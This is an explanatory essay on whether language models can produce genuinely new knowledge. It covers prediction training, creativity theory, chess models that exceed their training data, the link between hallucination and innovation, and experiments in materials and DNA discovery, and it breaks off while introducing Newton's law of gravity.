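# Do AI systems only repackage recorded human knowledge? Prediction, novelty and original discovery

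## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time using the text so far to estimate what is likely to come next. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the program predicts a very large body of existing writing well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models.

Many people conclude from this description that AI systems cannot originate anything. They argue that these systems compress recorded human knowledge into a predictive model, and that the fast progress of recent years reflects how much of that knowledge the models have absorbed. The claim has many wordings and no identifiable author. "Recorded human knowledge" here means the text, code, games and data that people had produced before a model was trained.

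That sentence contains three separate claims. The source claim is that everything these systems can do comes from recorded human knowledge. The pace claim is that progress looks fast because the systems are working through a stock of knowledge that took people centuries to build, so progress should slow once the stock runs out. The novelty claim is that a predictor of human records cannot produce anything the records do not already contain.

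Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A mathematician may learn every technique she has from books and teachers and still prove a new theorem, in which case the source claim is true of her and the novelty claim is false. A program that learned a game by playing against itself would use no records of human play, yet it might rediscover only what good players already knew. If developers had exhausted the useful text years ago, that text alone could not explain the gains made since, even if all earlier gains depended on it. So the inference marked by "therefore" in the common claim needs a separate argument.

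### Training by prediction

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact comes next and adjusts the settings to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

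Suppose the text is "The kettle began to whistle", and that after "The kettle" the model gives "began" a probability of 0.2, then "to" 0.9, then "whistle" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.11 and 2.30, which add up to a loss of 4.02. More than half of the loss comes from "whistle", the word to which the model gave the lowest probability. If an adjustment to the model raises that probability to 0.4, the word's share of the loss drops to 0.92 and the total to 2.63. Developers repeat this process over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and call the result a base model.

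*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026), which argues against machine discovery, points out that the lowest loss a model can reach is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows all the probabilities. A model would reach it by matching the distribution of its training text exactly, so a perfect score means perfect imitation. This is the strongest support for the case against machine discovery, since nothing in the formula favours a sentence better than the ones people wrote. But the formula covers only text that exists. What a model does with a question nobody has asked depends on which regularities training left in its settings, and the loss alone does not determine that.

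The program generates text by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it and repeating. It divides each token's raw score z by a temperature setting, τ, before turning the scores into probabilities, so p(v) is proportional to exp(z_v/τ). If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at τ = 1, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at τ = 2. Low temperatures suit factual work, and higher ones suit creative writing. A program that always takes the most probable token tends to repeat itself.

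A language model can therefore produce continuations other than the most likely one, but this only partly answers the sceptics. Fortune (2025) quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that in most great cases of discovery or art people want the most interesting output rather than the most likely one. Raising the temperature makes unlikely outputs more frequent, but most of them are worthless.

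### Rewards and checkers

Something has to pick out a model's good outputs. *On Interpolatable Archives* quotes Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf, who compare a perfect language model to Borges's imaginary library, which contains every truth alongside countless contradictions of it, and where "nothing tells the true from the false". A checker is anything outside the model that can tell good outputs of a given kind from bad ones, such as the rules of a game, a program run, an experiment or a proof assistant (software that verifies a formal proof line by line).

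Reinforcement learning brings a signal of this sort into training. The model produces outputs, some of which earn a reward, and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable, whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a "child machine" in which a reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. He also noted that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of them. This limit is one reason to train a model on prediction first. A model that has learned from a great deal of text will get some hard problems right some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then reward those answers.

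In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model to maximise the second model's expected score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. A large β keeps the language model close to what it learned from text. This kind of training does not refute the source claim, because the reward is derived from human opinion. A checker can instead reward a program for passing its tests or a proof for being valid, and that reward does not depend on anyone having written the program or proof before.

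Current systems go through several such stages after prediction training, though outsiders can't easily determine the balance between them. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for prediction training. He cited "what people say on Twitter", so the claim is hearsay, though from a well-placed person.

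Kimuya and colleagues maintain that the later stages of training do "not alter the fundamental next-token prediction mechanism". This is right as a description of the machinery, since the finished system still assigns probabilities to tokens and draws from them. But after reinforcement learning those probabilities also reflect what earned a reward, so they are no longer estimates of what a human writer would put next. The premise "it only predicts human text" describes the base model, and an argument that starts from it needs an extra step to apply to the systems people use.

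### What would count as new

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden (2004), a philosopher of cognitive science, separates two senses of "creativity". Psychological creativity means having an idea that is new to the person who has it. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in this sense, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Historical creativity is the special case in which, so far as anyone knows, nobody had the idea before.

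Both senses apply to machines. An output is new to the system if it appeared in neither the training data nor anything users showed the system, and new to history if nobody had produced it before. Both are harder to establish for a model than for a schoolgirl, who can tell you whether she has read the play. A model's training data is too large to read through and usually closed to outsiders. It may contain test answers, or close variants of them, without anyone noticing, a problem known as contamination. Boden adds that the girl deserves less credit if someone had been steering the conversation and feeding her the key ideas, and a long prompt from an expert can do the same for a model. A claimed discovery therefore needs a provenance check, which is a search of the literature, the prompt and the training data for earlier versions of it.

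Boden also sorts creativity by how ideas come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", and finds new ideas that the style allows, such as a new chess combination or a new molecule of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Kekulé dropped that assumption and opened up aromatic chemistry.

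Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. She also insists that the great majority of historically creative work, by professional scientists as well as artists, is exploratory. Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. Most scientists would never count as original if the word were reserved for transformations.

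In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a machine. A program could pair stored concepts endlessly, but it lacked the world knowledge that lets a person see which pairings have a point. Recorded human knowledge supplies much or all of that world knowledge. On Boden's account, a machine must absorb it to be creative in this way, so absorbing it can hardly be what rules creativity out. Whether a system can also discard the pointless pairings is a separate question.

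A cruder scale is more practical for judging a finished piece of research. A new result is a previously unknown answer to an existing question. A new method is a previously unknown way of reaching an answer, ideally one that also works on other problems. A new framework introduces concepts or questions that did not exist before, as Kekulé's ring did.

### Who holds the claim, and in what form

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf argues against machine originality by comparing language models to himself as a student. He got straight As and could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except useless variations on known theories. He thinks language models are the same kind of student because they do "manifold filling", which means filling the gaps between things people already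 know. A breakthrough, he argues, requires someone to ask what nobody has dared to ask, as Copernicus did against all the knowledge of his day or, in machine-learning terms, "despite all his training dataset". Wolf expects AI to give us "a country of yes-men on servers", in response to the hope of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that it might compress a century of discovery into several years.

This is a claim about frameworks. Wolf says that "move 37", with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016, would not count, because the rules of Go had already defined the problem it solved. Nor would a mathematical proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, which he expected AI to produce soon. Inventing Go would count. To his credit, he set a clear standard in advance, but he estimates that people meet it only once or twice a year worldwide. One of his examples also fits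 the standard awkwardly. In his account, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, a known bacterial immune system, for gene editing. In Boden's terms, that looks like combination, because it puts a familiar thing to an unfamiliar use, and combination is closer than overturning astronomy to what a model trained on a wide range of text might manage.

Wolf's forecast holds "if we just continue on current trends", so he does not say that prediction makes breakthroughs impossible, either. He blames what developers reward and measure, which is success on exams with known answers and agreement with the user. He suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about, to see whether it would ask the right questions.

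Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, objects to imitation itself. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal or a game-playing program acts, observes the result and corrects itself. In Sutton's view, a language model in use has no goal in the world, so there is no fact about whether what it said was right and nothing can surprise it. He gives a mechanism for the pace claim, because he expects language models to reach the limits of the data people have produced and systems that learn from their own experience to then overtake them.

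Patel pressed Sutton on mathematics, where models had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that mathematics is more like computation or planning, and that a system working on it "can have a goal to find the proof". He said the empirical world is different because its consequences have to be learned. His version of the claim therefore applies most strongly where only an experiment can check the answer.

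Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, sees language models as technologies that let people use what other people know, rather than as minds in the making. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group them with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People perceive a changing world, build new models of it and set new goals, and the technologies pass on the results. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues write. They add that models trained to reproduce the statistics of text should be least accurate where a situation is rare in the data or entirely new. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, maintains this position and calls the alternative view a category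 error.

Of the three, Farrell and colleagues state the source claim most strongly, but their argument does not establish the novelty claim. Their comparison with markets suggests the opposite, because a price summarises what countless buyers and sellers know, and none of them knew that summary beforehand. They say such summaries "both depend on and go beyond" what individuals know. They think large models might reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human" and unprecedented connections useful to science, but they deny that the model would be the discoverer. Someone who only wants to know whether large models will lead to new results can accept nearly everything they say.

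### What prediction might require

The usual reply to Sutton is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. Arithmetic is the simplest example. Suppose a document contains "7,431 × 286 =" and the model has to put a high probability on the digits that follow. If that product appears nowhere else in the data, the model can't have memorised it, and no set of examples could cover all such products. A model that reliably predicts the answer (2,125,266) and the answers to other new cases must be doing something equivalent to multiplication. Patel applied the same argument to the whole internet and said that to emulate trillions of tokens, "you would have to build a world model". A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton* described the mechanism. Minimising prediction error forces a system to compress its data, and compression favours abstractions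 over lists of instances, without any need for reward.

Sutton disagreed, answering that people have a model of the world and that copying what they say is only copying things that have one. He also doubted that anything in the training favours settings that work well on new cases, except where only one solution fits all the examples. Multiplication may be such a case, but much text is not, and there a shortcut that works on familiar examples could lower the loss nearly as much as the real mechanism. The argument from prediction therefore shows that a world model would help, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given system has acquired one, and the answer could differ by subject.

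The philosophical part of this dispute is much older than language models. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing replied that Lovelace's lack of evidence that a machine could learn did not show that none could. He also answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own "original work" was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He added that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to his own creativity, and answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether a machine or a person causes it.

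His most useful point is that the objection comes from an assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, that once a fact is before the mind, all its consequences are there too. If that were so, working out consequences would add nothing. But every theorem is implicit in the axioms, and mathematicians still have to find it. Similarly, a conclusion may follow from two papers that no one has read together. A discovery can therefore be new to history even if "it was all in the data". Working out consequences will not, however, supply a measurement that nobody has made, which is roughly where Sutton also put the limit.

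Turing also described what a positive answer would look like. He wrote that an idea presented to most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in return, like a neutron entering a nuclear pile below critical size. A few minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted he had no very convincing argument that it could.

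### Do models only interpolate?

A mathematical argument related to Wolf's "manifold filling" would, if sound, settle the novelty claim from first principles. The argument is that a trained model can only interpolate, or fill in between its data points, and discovery requires going beyond them. Kimuya and colleagues make this precise by defining a "Novelty Horizon", past which a model cannot perform a task reliably. By their definition, a task lies past the horizon if at least one of three conditions holds: the output falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the task needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or it needs information from after the training data ends.

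The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. New points on a board mostly land among the old ones, as intuition suggests. This stops being true when each point has hundreds of coordinates, because a point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than the old ones in any one direction, and the number of directions is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) describes this in terms of volume, which in high dimensions lies mostly near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 per cent of the volume is in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius.

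In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about eleven trillion points. At d = 512, the low end of the range that Kimuya and colleagues give for the internal vectors of language models, it is about 2 × 10^74. Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so they also tested photographs. They took small random selections from the 512 numbers that a network already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, uses to represent each picture. With 10 of those numbers, 90 per cent of the test images lay within the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per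 cent with 30.

Networks of this kind still classify new photographs well, although nearly every case counts as extrapolation by the hull criterion. Being outside the hull therefore cannot be what makes a task impossible. These experiments used images and the theorem is about idealised points, but the problem for the Novelty Horizon is general, because the hull condition would put routine successes beyond the horizon along with any discoveries. The condition can also put something new within the horizon, since an alloy recipe halfway between two known recipes is inside the hull but may have properties nobody has seen.

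The intuition that networks interpolate may hold in a better-chosen space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity in the last hidden layer of trained networks and found that it occupies a space of few dimensions, with fewer dimensions in better networks. Most test samples fall inside the hull in that space. In this sense networks interpolate, but among features that they formed in training, and two inputs that are neighbours there may look nothing alike. Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that hull membership is not the relevant criterion. Kimuya and colleagues allow for "an appropriate vector space" without specifying which one, yet whether a network counts as interpolating depends on that choice.

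They also asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write scripts generating data for a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, once given only the voltages and currents and once given the full laboratory procedure, and compared the output with real measurements. The scripts matched the measurements poorly. In the real circuit, separate noise in the voltage and current readings produced deviations from Ohm's law of about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms. In the data generated without the procedure, the deviations were about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, because the script had calculated one quantity from the other. The data generated with the procedure stayed below 0.3 volts and never reached the range in which the diodes matter.

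That is fair evidence that the model built a poor simulation even when it had the procedure, but much weaker evidence for a horizon. Kimuya and colleagues say the circuit meets all three conditions at once, so we can't tell from the failure which of them, if any, was responsible. One of the conditions is only that the model had never been given the relevant measurements, and a physicist with no access to the apparatus would also have had to guess at the sensor's noise. Among other remedies, they propose letting the model use a circuit simulator, though they add that it would then no longer be a pure language model. By that standard, their argument already excludes a system that sends its proofs to a proof assistant and revises the ones that fail.

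## Predictors that exceed their data: chess games and materials

Two sets of experiments come close to a clean test of the novelty claim. In both, researchers trained models only to predict examples, with no reward and no checker, and then looked for abilities that none of the examples displayed. The first set, from 2024, used chess games and models that were small even for that time. The second, from 2026, used chemical compounds and DNA sequences.

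### Chess models stronger than their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess server. Each game was a string of moves in standard notation, and the models learned to predict the string one character at a time. They never received the rules of chess or a picture of the board. The researchers built three training sets from games whose players were all rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. A rating summarises a player's results, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points available in their games.

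Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for the model capped at 1000 is about 1450.) The model capped at 1000 was therefore at least 400 points stronger than any player in its training data, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 90% of the points. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

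Imitation alone cannot explain the gain, and Zhang and colleagues proved as much. Suppose the data come from k players, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and write f_i for the probabilities with which player i chooses moves. The model with the lowest possible loss predicts their average:

f̄ = (1/k) Σ f_i

Let R be the average quality of the moves a player makes. Because R is a weighted sum of the probabilities, the quality of the average is the average of the qualities, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

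R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

A model that perfectly imitates the players in its data and samples its moves at temperature 1 plays exactly as well as those players do on average. In this setting, the sceptics are provably right that prediction alone does not produce better play than the data.

The theorem no longer applies at lower temperatures, because the model then no longer draws from the average. A temperature of τ raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the right move and 10 per cent choose each of six wrong moves. At τ = 0.5 the model squares these shares, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. The right move's share is then 0.16/0.22, or about 73 per cent. Near zero the model in effect takes a majority vote, always playing the most popular move.

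The vote works here because the players make different mistakes. If the other 60 per cent of players all make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote, and a low temperature makes the model worse than the people it copies. The table gives the chance of the right move in both cases.

| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
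| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A vote can also be right when every voter is more likely to be wrong. Suppose two players each choose the right move 45 per cent of the time and make a particular blunder the other 55 per cent, but the blunder is different for each player. A low-temperature copy of either player would always blunder. Their average puts 45 per cent on the right move and 27.5 per cent on each blunder, so a low-temperature copy of the pair would always choose the right move.

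To test whether the chess models gained in this way, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the moves in 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, and most of that gain came from large improvements in a few positions. The voting account predicts this pattern, since a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

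"Majority vote" needs some qualification. After about move 15, almost every position in the data occurs only once, so the records contain one player's choice and there is usually no majority to count. The model has to estimate what many such players would do in a position that none of them ever faced. A lookup table of past games could not do that, however large. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's internal activity, positions with similar winning chances tended to lie near each other, although the only information about winning chances in training was each game's result.

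Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors. Better players may share the same gaps in understanding, which a vote cannot remove. In support, the researchers found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because three training sets are very few and stronger players would also vary less if they agreed more often on good moves.

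The system played at a standard that nobody in its training data had reached, but stronger players had already reached it, and the researchers had to discard their games to set up the experiment. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess transformer beat the model capped at 1500 in 163 of 200 games and lost seven. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Play beyond any human level came from systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the results of games against itself.

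### Combining what separate people know

Voting is only one way for a model to outdo its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three such ways by inventing a world of fictional people and places and simulating experts who wrote about it. Because the world was invented, a model could not have learned its facts in earlier training. The experts knew different parts of this world, and the researchers knew exactly which parts each expert knew.

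The first mechanism, "skill denoising", is the one from chess. Each of 100 experts held correct beliefs about 20 per cent of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest. A small model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

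Outside a simulation, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception about it. "Skill selection" can overcome this problem if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field, always wrong in the other's, and publish only in their own. Each would get half marks on an exam covering both fields. A model that predicts their writing would get full marks at any temperature, because it learned each field only from its expert. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that every player was equally likely to supply every move. In the simulation, Abreu and colleagues obtained nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough of them and they kept to their specialities.

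Selection explains much of why chatbots seem superhuman. No single person can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, but each topic has experts who have written about it, and a chatbot can draw on all of them. Its breadth is therefore consistent with the claim that AI systems only repackage recorded human knowledge, and is not evidence of originality.

"Skill generalization" is more interesting, because no single expert knows the answer. One expert might write that a fictional politician was born in a certain town, and another that the town lies in a certain province. Neither could name the politician's province of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on separate facts like these, together with 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could have worked out. The model completed 34 per cent of the two-step facts that spanned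 two experts. Guessing from simple associations between names would have scored 20 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, and passed 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate step before answering.

This is a toy version of Turing's point about consequences that nobody has yet drawn. The joined facts were absent from the training text and unknown to every simulated expert. This disproves the strongest form of the novelty claim, that a predictor can never state a truth its records do not contain. However, the model was rather poor at joining facts. It answered nearly all the single-step questions correctly but failed to join about two-thirds of the pairs unless it could write out the middle step. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework covers combining existing skills but not discovering new ones.

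### Estimating what the data leave out

Many discoveries are truths that the existing record doesn't settle, such as an unrecorded compound that turns out to be stable, whereas joining two known facts yields something they already implied. Producing unrecorded statements is easy, but producing ones that are also true is difficult. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared the output of small open models with their entire training corpora, searching for passages similar in meaning as well as wording. They warn that nonsense counts as novel on such a measure, so they kept only correct answers when they tested particular subjects.

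The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how much a sample leaves out. Suppose a naturalist records 10,000 birds, and 300 of these records are the only ones of their species. Dividing 300 by 10,000 gives a 3 per cent chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list. If we remove one record at random, there is a 3 per cent chance that it was the only record of its species, and so would have been new to someone with only the other 9,999. The next bird is about as likely to be new to someone with all 10,000.

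The missing mass is the chance that the next observation will be something unseen, and a monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate of the missing mass that holds for any underlying distribution. With a million independent samples, the estimate falls within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth at least 99 times in 100. With the naturalist's 10,000, the margin is about 6 points, which is too wide to be of much use to her, but language models learn from far larger samples.

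### Why unseen truths bring falsehoods with them

Researchers first applied the missing mass to language models to explain why they produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Their example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Training data contain many such facts but omit many more. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, just as it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. If half of all new posts about people's lunches report something not in the training data, a calibrated model must give about half of its probability for such posts to lunches it has never read about.

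The trouble is that it has no means of telling the true ones apart. For every real lunch there are vast numbers of equally plausible ones that nobody ate, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In words, Kalai and Vempala proved that

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small corrections

If half of the lunch posts in the training data occur exactly once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. This is true even if the training data contain no errors.

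The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not cover systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. It also does not explain invented book titles, since most real titles appear in the data more than once. Developers can reduce falsehoods through further training, though this makes models somewhat less calibrated. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on facts they had learned well. The models made fewer false statements, but a model that only repeats what it has seen often will never say anything new.

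Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its "innovation". They showed that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, innovation and hallucination are "two sides of the same coin", and that more training data alone does not help once a model innovates. The result rests partly on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Science depends on that assumption being false, since a chemist who has studied a thousand oxides considers some unfamiliar formulas more plausible than others. The result therefore does not prove that predictors cannot discover anything.

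### A theory with room for discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption. It divides statements into those in the training data, a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible but do not settle, and a huge remainder of arbitrary claims. A discovery is a true statement from the frontier, where each candidate's probability of being true lies between two limits, α and β.

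Their first result gives the average ratio of discoveries to falsehoods that a model produces on the frontier. If every candidate there has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the model produces one discovery per falsehood. At 90 per cent it produces nine discoveries per falsehood, though such candidates are safe extensions of what people already know. At 10 per cent it produces nine falsehoods per discovery. No learning method can avoid this trade-off, because it follows from how far the data settle the question.

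Two further theorems use the monofact rate to set a ceiling and a floor on a model's expected probability of stating a discovery. The ceiling is β times the sum of the monofact rate, the calibration error and a small sampling term. The floor is α times the share of unseen output that stays on the frontier, times what is left of the monofact rate after subtracting the calibration error and small corrections. As an invented example, take a monofact rate of 30 per cent, a calibration error of 5 points, candidates with a 20 to 50 per cent chance of truth (α = 0.2, β = 0.5), and a model that keeps 60 per cent of its unseen output on the frontier. Without the small terms, the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5 per cent, and the floor is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25, or 3 per cent. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so the theorems are more useful for predicting a direction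 than an exact number.

Both theorems use a naturalist's reasoning that if many facts of some kind appear only once in a sample, the sample has missed many others. A well-calibrated model will therefore give some probability to things it has not seen, including discoveries. The facts that appear only once, called monofacts, make a model invent details such as what someone ate for lunch, but they also leave it room to propose new compounds.

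### Compounds and DNA edits the models had not seen

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues took two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, whose training data end in June and August 2024. They trained each further on examples from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database of compounds. The test compounds had formulas that first appeared in the database's September 2025 version. In a second round of training, the models learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which had been given the answers to those training examples but was not used in the test.

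The prompt helps the model a lot by naming the chemical elements, stating several properties, and listing the positions of the atoms in the crystal without identifying the element at each position. The model has to supply the formula. One published example specifies iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony and lists 36 positions, and the answer, MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, has 36 atoms. So someone has steered the conversation, in Boden's terms, and the task is closer to solving a puzzle with a known solution than to deciding which material would be worth looking for.

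The genomics task is similar. A model receives a stretch of 200 DNA letters and the desired changes in its activity in three types of human cell, and must name the single edit that produces them. The data came out in October 2024, after both models' cutoffs, and the researchers randomly held back some examples for the test.

In both tasks, "discovery" means exactly recovering the recorded answer. As far as anyone can check, the answers were new to the system. Before the extra training, the original models predicted the test compounds less well than the training compounds, and 72 per cent of the test compounds combined elements that never occurred together as a set in the materials training data. However, a compound may have been in a journal for years before the database listed it. The answers were not new to history, because someone had already recorded each one. The scoring could not have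 detected historical novelty, because it would have counted a real but unrecorded compound as false even if it met every requirement.

The researchers then varied the monofact rate of the extra training data from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, keeping the number of examples the same. For materials, a monofact was a set of elements represented by only one compound. For DNA, it was a sequence with no close relative in the training set. Discovery rose with the monofact rate for both models in both fields. With 16 attempts at each compound, gpt-oss-20b recovered 21.3 per cent of them at a monofact rate of zero, 22.5 per cent at one half and 27.8 per cent at the maximum. Without the atomic positions, the figures were 13.9, 15.3 and 20.6 per cent. Allowing the model more reasoning before it answered raised all the scores, and they still increased with the monofact rate.

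The gain of about 6.5 points is well outside the reported margins of error. Still, a model whose extra training contained no monofacts recovered a fifth of the compounds, so most of the ability must have come from elsewhere, presumably the original training and the information in the prompt.

The results fit the theory less closely than the headline suggests. When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested on held-back compounds from the same 2024 database as the training data, discoveries and falsehoods rose together, as the theorems predict. On the 2025 compounds, 98 to 99 per cent of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly grow. Instead, more monofacts led to more discoveries and fewer falsehoods. That is a better outcome than a bigger share of unseen guesses, but the theory does not predict it, because the theorems concern the distribution that produced the training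 data and the newer compounds had a substantially different mix of elements.

Calibration mattered, as the theory predicts. Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the second round of training with the same data shown three or five times instead of once. Each set's monofact rate stayed the same, but calibration error now rose with the monofact rate, and the link between that rate and discovery vanished. Repetition helped at low monofact rates but did harm at high ones, probably because a model shown the same rare compound five times starts to memorise it instead of treating it as one draw from a larger supply.

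Variety could also explain the result, since a training set full of monofacts covers more combinations of elements. To rule this out, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 compounds that all drew on the same 5,000 combinations, and discovery still rose as they increased the monofact rate from 0 to 40 per cent. This control is good but not perfect. At a rate of zero, every combination has two compounds. At 40 per cent, 4,000 combinations have one compound each and the other 1,000 have six, so the gain could come partly from the model seeing some chemical families in much greater depth.

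Monofacts from one field did little on their own to help discovery in another. Models trained only on the DNA examples recovered far fewer compounds, whatever the monofact rate. When the researchers added DNA examples to a full set of materials examples, the models tended to discover more materials as the DNA monofact rate rose, though the increase was uneven. At the highest rate, they discovered slightly more than models trained on materials alone.

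## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

A model can recover a missing compound without containing any account of why that compound is stable. Scientists usually want the account too, and planetary motion is the classic example of the difference. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two masses:

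F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Newton's law also applies to things that aren't planets, such as a falling apple, whose motion can't be worked out from Kepler's ellipses. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared. That comes to about 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the value calculated from the size of the moon's orbit and the time it takes to go round.

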